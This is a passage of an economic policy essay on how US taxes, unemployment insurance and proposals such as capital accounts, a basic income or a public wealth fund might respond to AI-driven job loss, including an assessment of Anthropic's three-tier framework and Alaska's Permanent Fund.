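They recommend moving first toward taxes on consumption. A person who lives on investments pays no payroll tax, but would pay a consumption tax when they spent money. A constant consumption tax also does not discourage saving the way a tax on ordinary investment returns does, because it applies equally to spending now and later. Raising all current American tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5%.

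A flat consumption tax takes the same share of spending from rich and poor, so Korinek and Lockwood combine it with an equal payment to everyone. At a 37.5% rate, someone who bought $20,000 of goods would pay $7,500 in tax, and someone who bought $200,000 would pay $75,000. If each received a $10,000 payment, the first would gain $2,500 overall and the second would lose $65,000. The 37.5% rate would only replace current revenue, so funding the payments would require a higher rate or spending cuts elsewhere.

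AI systems might later use a growing share of resources for purposes that never lead to human consumption. A consumption tax would miss that activity, so Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly in that case. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly estimate at about 4%. A higher rate would give people more to consume now but leave less capital to produce income later.

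Korinek and Lockwood would at first tax AI services only when consumers buy them, because taxing businesses' computing equipment discourages useful investment. By that reasoning, Wyden's proposed tax on data centers, now before Congress, would come too early. But their analysis doesn't consider using taxes to influence how companies develop AI. Someone who wanted to slow job losses might accept lower investment.

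The United States is also less prepared for this change than Europe. European countries could raise their existing value-added taxes, while the US federal government has no general consumption tax. American states collect sales taxes, but a new federal tax would require its own law and rules. Path dependence suggests that Congress would first adjust the income tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, suggests that a larger change should not be ruled out, because governments introduced modern income taxes and later value-added taxes in response to major economic shifts, though sometimes belatedly.

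Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, thinks the current tax system can handle AI job loss. He argues that when AI replaces a worker, the work still produces income, and existing income taxes apply to profits as well as wages. He accepts that tax rates may need to change and that payroll taxes may become less desirable. He is right that the federal government would not lose all its revenue, but it would collect less from each dollar that moved from wages to lightly taxed capital. UI also cannot draw on corporate income taxes unless legislators change its funding.

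### Whether April 2020 was a harder test

Holtz-Eakin also argued in a commentary that unemployment insurance will withstand AI because it withstood the pandemic. Unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020 alone, so state offices probably had to process more claims at once during the pandemic than they would because of AI.

A lasting shock would instead test UI's finances and time limits. One way to compare the two shocks is to add up the extra unemployment in each year. According to the Labor Department, unemployment averaged 3.7% in fiscal 2019, 7.3% in 2020, 6.0% in 2021 and 3.8% in 2022. The rates for 2020 through 2022 exceeded the 2019 rate by 3.6, 2.3 and 0.1 points, for a total of 6 points.

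If AI raised unemployment from 4% to 10% and kept it there for five years, the same calculation would give 30, five times the pandemic's total. Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario also gives 30 if its two-point rise happens steadily over thirty years, because the average increase is one point. Neither total includes people who stop looking for work. Either shock could look much less serious in any one month than April 2020 did, but people would lose far more work over time.

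The cost of regular state unemployment benefits rose to $125 billion in fiscal 2020, but the pandemic shock passed quickly, and the cost fell to $61 billion in 2021 and $22 billion in 2022. If unemployment stayed at 10%, benefits would cost about $100 billion every year, even if only 24% of unemployed people received them. States also paid for benefits during the pandemic partly by borrowing from the federal government. These loans peaked at almost $55 billion in April 2021, and California has still not repaid its share.

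Holtz-Eakin argues more convincingly that Congress does not need to replace the rest of the safety net just because AI is a new cause of poverty. Eligibility for Medicaid, food assistance and cash welfare does not depend on whether AI caused someone's poverty. But these programs mainly help people with very low incomes, and food assistance requires many adults to work or train. A displaced office worker with savings or an employed spouse could lose most of their own income and still get little help.

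NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) also treats mass unemployment as an old problem, but argues that the pandemic programs were a patchwork and that Congress should reform UI itself before the next downturn. Reform would raise low benefits and close many gaps in coverage, but it would not by itself create jobs or replace shrinking payroll tax revenue.

The Labor Department's forecast uses the White House's assumption that unemployment will stay at 3.7% from 2027 to 2031, so it does not account for either kind of shock. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting some programs on a small scale now, or passing laws with automatic triggers. For example, a new version of Trade Adjustment Assistance could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and the government could start buying company shares if capital's share of income rose too far. They point out that much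 of the debate about Chinese imports took place only after the damage to workers and towns had become entrenched.

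## Whether adapting existing programs closes off larger reforms

Longer unemployment benefits could handle a moderate shock from AI but not a lasting fall in the demand for human work, and nobody yet knows which will happen. Congress could expand unemployment insurance (UI) now and leave larger reforms until it knows more. These reforms include a universal basic income, a public wealth fund (which would invest on the public's behalf), and capital accounts (which would give individuals their own investments). Waiting is safe only if expanding UI doesn't make these reforms harder to pass.

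Small differences in institutions can have large effects after a shock. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, borrow an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of Europeans and made labor scarce. Serfdom grew stronger in eastern Europe, where lords used their power to hold wages down, but feudalism weakened in western Europe, where they did not. Nagar and Eaves think AI could be a similar critical juncture, and that governments that fail to adapt will leave the outcome to their existing laws.

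### Relieving the pressure for reform

A temporary benefit helps people through an emergency, but it also removes the most urgent reason to fix the permanent program. Monroe counts nine times that Congress has temporarily expanded UI during a recession or crisis. The Extended Benefits program of 1970 should have made some of those laws unnecessary by automatically adding weeks of benefits, but flawed triggers have kept its role very small. Because emergency laws did the same job, legislators had less reason to fix the triggers.

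Similarly, in the Trade Act of 1974, Congress adopted Nixon's stopgap for workers who had lost jobs to imports, but not the national unemployment insurance standards that were meant to follow it. Those workers' unions then probably had less to gain from fighting for other workers. But bills for national standards had already failed in the 1940s, when there was no such stopgap, so opposition from states and employers may be enough to explain why Congress didn't adopt them.

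For its 2024 Risks That Matter survey, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked more than 27,000 people in 27 member countries about AI and social policy. About 35% thought AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years, with little difference by education. The table compares support for four policies between this group and people who were less worried, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and job security.

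| Policy | Support among people who expect AI to replace them | Support among others |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on robots | About 60% | About 47% |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| Adult training | About 53% | Over 60% |
| Larger unemployment benefits | About half | Slightly lower |

The people most worried about AI were less keen on retraining than everyone else. In countries with higher social spending, worried people were also less likely to support a basic income or larger unemployment benefits. We would expect this if existing programs relieve the pressure for new ones. But the survey covers a single year, and people in generous welfare states may need less additional help. Support for robot taxes among worried people was high everywhere.

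There is therefore some evidence that stopgaps delay reform, but it doesn't show that a larger reform would have passed without them.

### Who would defend an expanded program

Suppose Congress let a displaced accountant collect $800 a week in unemployment insurance for several years, or $41,600 a year. If a later Congress replaced that insurance with a basic income of $15,000 a year, the accountant would lose $26,600 a year, while a former cashier who had been collecting $200 a week would gain $4,600. Because benefits are tied to past wages, people who used to be well paid would have the strongest reason to resist a flat payment, and they also tend to have more political influence.

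Something similar happened with Dutch disability insurance, where people stayed on benefits for years and the Social Democrats lost almost half their members because of cuts. The Americans who received expanded unemployment insurance in 2020 had no comparable influence.

A benefit can lapse even when it reaches tens of millions of families. In March 2021 Congress raised the Child Tax Credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under 6 and $3,000 for older ones, and gave the full amount to parents with no earnings, whom the ordinary credit excludes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began monthly payments that July, and by December they covered about 61 million children. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021. The expansion then lapsed, and child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022, partly because other pandemic aid had also ended.

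The larger child tax credit expired at the end of 2021 because Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, would not support the bill that would have extended it. He had wanted to limit the credit to parents who worked. The older credit survived, and Congress raised it to $2,200 in 2025.

So recipients seem to protect a program mainly when they depend on it for years and have organizations to represent them. Severe AI displacement could create such a group. But the Dutch recipients were resisting cuts, and there is little evidence that recipients block larger programs that leave them no worse off. Congress could avoid the accountant's objection by letting existing recipients keep the higher payment until it runs out.

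### Competition for money and attention

Programs compete for money. Revenue from a data center tax that is spent on retraining cannot also go into a public wealth fund. The bill that would have extended the larger Child Tax Credit also contained money for preschool, health care and clean energy, and the House limited the credit's extension to one year to hold down the bill's official cost.

However, a basic income would use far more money than a UI expansion. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling estimates that two universal payment plans would each cost more than $3 trillion a year. He calculates that the government could instead fund 20 million jobs at $75,000 each ($1.5 trillion in total), along with child allowances, wage bonuses, and wage insurance or training for 50 million people, and still save about $1 trillion. His comparison assumes that the government could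 find 20 million suitable workers and manage them well, which would be much harder than sending out payments. Still, anyone worried that UI would crowd out a basic income should also consider the programs that a basic income would leave less money for.

Legislators' attention may be limited too. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, warns that politicians who want to act on AI job loss but lack good proposals will slightly change policies they already favor, such as tariffs or breaking up technology companies. Congress might then consider the problem solved. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the many recent proposals as "a soup, not a plan".

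It is conjecture that adapting existing programs closes off larger reforms, because Congress can pass old and new ideas together. The Social Security Act of 1935 created both unemployment insurance and old-age pensions, and the CARES Act of 2020 combined larger unemployment benefits with checks for most households. An emergency lets legislators pass several measures at once, even if it may give them little time to think.

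### Tying income to past work

Unemployment insurance bases payments on former wages, so each expansion gives the most money to people who had well-paid jobs. If jobs became permanently scarce, a 50-year-old former manager could receive a good income for years while a 22-year-old who had never found work received nothing.

Health insurance ties people to work even more tightly. Kathryn Edwards, the economist who wrote about the pandemic supplements, argues in The Daily Item (2026) that health insurance is the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment program. Americans who lose their jobs can keep their employer's plan only if they pay the employer's share as well as their own. Otherwise, they can buy a private plan or apply for Medicaid, but they may have to spend their savings to qualify for Medicaid, which now also has a work requirement. Extending UI benefits would leave them with the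 same insurance options.

American programs have repeatedly returned to work requirements. After the Senate rejected Nixon's income floor for families, Congress created a tax credit for workers, and in 2022 the Child Tax Credit again excluded parents without earnings. This pattern is the best-supported part of the case that existing programs hold back larger ones.

Even so, the programs may result from Americans' belief in work more than they cause it. Sperling notes that New Deal officials preferred jobs to unconditional payments, even when the payments were more efficient. In the OECD survey, people who thought many recipients did not deserve their benefits favored training and robot taxes but were less likely to support unemployment benefits or a basic income. If beliefs like these explain the requirements, Congress would probably reject an unconditional payment whether or not it expanded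 UI first.

### The case for starting with unemployment insurance

*Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, by the economist Gimbel in The Argument, takes the opposite view. Gimbel argues that because we don't know which workers AI will displace, the government should strengthen a program that helps people in any industry rather than create "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist anymore, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have wasted money.

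This is a strong argument against programs for particular occupations, but it applies less to a basic income, which also covers every occupation. Gimbel objects that a basic income would need new infrastructure and difficult decisions about who qualifies. A payment to everyone would require fewer such decisions than UI does, though Congress would still have to decide, for example, whether immigrants and children should receive it.

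Several commenters on The Argument's website asked exactly how Gimbel would improve unemployment insurance. One pointed out that employment research describes the past, while AI systems had progressed in about a year from doing tasks that take people 30 minutes to doing tasks that take four or five hours. The best systems can now often do software tasks that take people a day or more.

Another reader asked what UI would need if AI could do every job. The time limit and the job-search rule would have to go, because people could not find work. People who had quit a job or had never had one would also need to qualify. The reader concluded that with these changes "we just reinvented UBI".

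That is nearly right. The program would still pay only people without jobs, so anyone who found work would lose the benefit. Suppose it paid $350 a week and someone took a part-time job at $300. They would be $50 a week worse off. To fix this, the government could reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned:

Payment = 350 − 0.5 × weekly earnings

The worker would then receive $200 from the government and have $500 in total. The payment would fall to zero once the worker earned $700 a week. This is a negative income tax, which the automation commission asked Congress to study in 1966. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that used an automated system to compare 24 policies, recommends a negative income tax as the center of a gradual response to AI.

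Congress did some of this in 2020, when it lengthened unemployment benefits and extended them to the self-employed, while states relaxed their job-search rules. The changes took only weeks, which supports Gimbel's point about speed, but all of them had ended by the autumn of 2021. Governments can clearly widen an existing program step by step, but in the United States neither the UI expansion nor the fuller Child Tax Credit lasted long enough to lead to another step.

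### Anthropic's three tiers

*Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework* (2026), a plan from the company that makes the Claude AI models, starts with existing programs and leaves the largest reforms for later. It matches its proposals to three levels of unemployment.

| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Capital accounts for more people, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that retrain staff and keep them |
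| 2 | About 10% | Automatic extension of UI, monthly payments to people it does not cover, possible rules to slow layoffs |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Longer UI with a common floor, larger wage insurance, new taxes, possibly a basic income or public wealth fund |

Before any of this, Anthropic wants better data on AI and employment, a government unit to monitor both, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance (UI). The monthly payments in the second tier would go to people who had used up their UI benefits and to new jobseekers who could show they had looked for work for some time, so a graduate who had never been hired could qualify. Anthropic says it is not ready to recommend particular policies from its list of new taxes and payments for the third tier.

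Anthropic also warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by "entrenching the link between income and employment". It expects some of them to be phased out if unemployment approaches the third tier. Wage insurance is an obvious example of a measure that ties income to employment, because it pays only people who have found another job. Yet Anthropic would make it larger and longer-lasting in the third tier. This fits poorly with the warning, though it could still help people who found lower-paid work.

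Programs may also be difficult to phase out. Nixon's stopgap lasted for decades, and the Dutch government needed about twenty years to bring disability insurance under control. If Congress wants a measure to be temporary, it would do better to write the conditions for ending it into the original law.

Anthropic's most useful idea for keeping larger reforms possible is that long-term benefits should gradually approach a common floor. Anthropic does not specify the amount of the floor or a schedule for reaching it. The table shows how this might work with a floor of $350 a week for two workers, one whose benefit starts at $650 and one whose benefit starts at $200.

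| Time on benefits | Higher earner | Lower earner |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | $650 | $200 |
| 12 months | $550 | $250 |
| 18 months | $450 | $300 |
| 24 months | $350 | $350 |

After two years, neither worker would lose anything if Congress replaced UI with a flat payment of $350 a week. That floor would cost $18,200 a year per person, or about $310 billion for 17 million unemployed people, which is roughly 6% of the cost of paying $15,000 to every American. A falling benefit would also encourage the higher earner to look for work, but just as savings were running out.

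The tiers rely mainly on the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In June 2026 the rate was 4.3%, or about 7.3 million people in a labor force of 170 million. If AI displaced another 10 million workers and they all kept looking, unemployment would rise to 10.2% and reach the second tier. If half of them stopped looking, it would rise to only 7.5%, although just as many people would be out of work. Anthropic also recommends watching labor force participation, wages and workers' share of national income, but it does not give levels at which these would change the response.

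### The company's interest

Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, and it was preparing to go public when it published the framework (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*). Compensation could reduce opposition to AI, as it seems to have done for trade. Anthropic also says any rules to slow layoffs should apply to every company, since a company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. That argument is reasonable, and it also means Anthropic doesn't have to act first.

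In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic offers to help fund the responses it recommends and promises $200 million for research and $150 million for a fellowship program. None of this $350 million would pay for benefits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, which would cost the company and its shareholders money.

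Amodei's forecasts have also changed. According to Fortune (2026), he said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. A year later he emphasized that people might become far more productive at the tasks AI could not do, and the following month he returned to stronger warnings. The framework is designed for several outcomes instead of a forecast, so it doesn't depend on which of these statements is right.

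Some of its economic reasoning comes from papers by Anton Korinek, including work with Lockwood on taxes. In *Transformative AI* (2026), slides for a Bank of England lecture, Korinek lists the Anthropic Institute as an affiliation and says the views are personal. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but legislators should get independent estimates of what AI companies could afford to pay.

### Accounts that give people capital

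Anthropic's proposal for capital accounts would build on Trump Accounts, which Congress created in July 2025. The Treasury puts $1,000 into one of these investment accounts for each eligible American child born from 2025 through 2028. Families and others can add money, and the child generally cannot withdraw any before turning 18.

An existing program that gives children accounts could be a step away from tying benefits to work, because a child gets the money whether or not the parents have jobs. Anthropic wants to make the accounts permanent and extend them to young adults, then to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Account holders could withdraw money to retrain or move.

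The accounts would grow too slowly to replace lost wages soon. If investments returned 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 would become about $1,280 in five years and $2,400 in 18. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want experiments with universal capital to start now, because spreading ownership widely would take decades. The roadmap also argues that capital is more secure than a basic income, which governments must keep choosing to pay.

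The accounts can now hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold shares in AI companies. This would spread the gains from AI, but it would also raise demand for shares in companies like Anthropic. It would concentrate people's savings in one industry, and account holders might then oppose taxes or safety rules that reduced the industry's profits. Index funds can already buy shares in publicly traded AI companies, so the accounts can share in some of the gains without a special rule.

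### What Alaska's fund shows

Alaska created a new institution that has lasted. In 1969 the state earned about $900 million from oil leases, which it spent within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral royalties. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025.

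The Alaska Permanent Fund has its own money, eligibility rules and payments, so it counts against the prediction that governments mostly adapt existing programs. However, it was not a response to job loss. Alaska already had unemployment insurance and welfare, and neither prevented the state from creating the fund. The oil money was new, and few groups had an established claim on it. Revenue from AI could offer a similar opportunity if Congress does not first promise all of it to existing programs.

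Alaska's dividend has been less secure than its fund. In 2016 the governor halved it, from about $2,050 to $1,022, to help close a budget deficit. The next year the state's Supreme Court ruled that legislators could decide the amount. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore full dividends, but legislators have usually paid less than the old formula would have given. Leicht worries that a government could stop paying a basic income once people without jobs had lost their political leverage. Alaska's experience partly supports this worry, because residents kept the dividend but could not protect its size.

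A national fund would also have to be enormous. Alaska now spends about 5% of its fund's value each year on dividends and public services. At that rate, paying 340 million Americans $1,000 each a year would require a fund of $6.8 trillion, and paying them $15,000 each would require about $100 trillion. A fund could share some of the gains from AI, but for many years it could only supplement UI.

### Designs that keep options open

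An automatic trigger can expand unemployment insurance (UI) without a new vote, which protects people when Congress cannot agree. But it could reduce the pressure for larger reforms, because legislators would face fewer emergencies. A trigger based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would detect lasting job loss better than one based on unemployment. Congress could also use a trigger to start a larger reform, such as beginning to move UI toward a common floor if that share stayed low for two years.

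A sunset clause, which ends a program on a set date unless legislators renew it, makes a stopgap easier to replace but may leave nothing in its place. Trade Adjustment Assistance and the expanded Child Tax Credit both expired this way. But Congress made most of the expiring tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 permanent in 2013, and most of the expiring individual tax cuts of 2017 permanent in 2025. Sunset clauses therefore seem riskiest for people with little political influence, which could include displaced workers. A safer version would end a temporary benefit only once employment has recovered or a permanent program has started.

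A payment system that could reach every adult would be the most flexible of these designs. It could deliver larger UI benefits, a negative income tax or dividends from a public fund. Britain's payroll records similarly let it create its furlough scheme quickly. AI Frontiers also argues that better payment systems would help with both the first job losses and later reforms. Such a system might also make it easier to send another round of temporary checks, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of being able to pay people quickly.

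The IRS has already built part of this system. It started monthly Child Tax Credit payments four months after Congress passed the law, mostly using tax returns that families had already filed. People with very low incomes often don't file, so the IRS had to ask them to register. To pay people affected by AI job loss, it would also need to find graduates who have never had a job and may never have filed a return.
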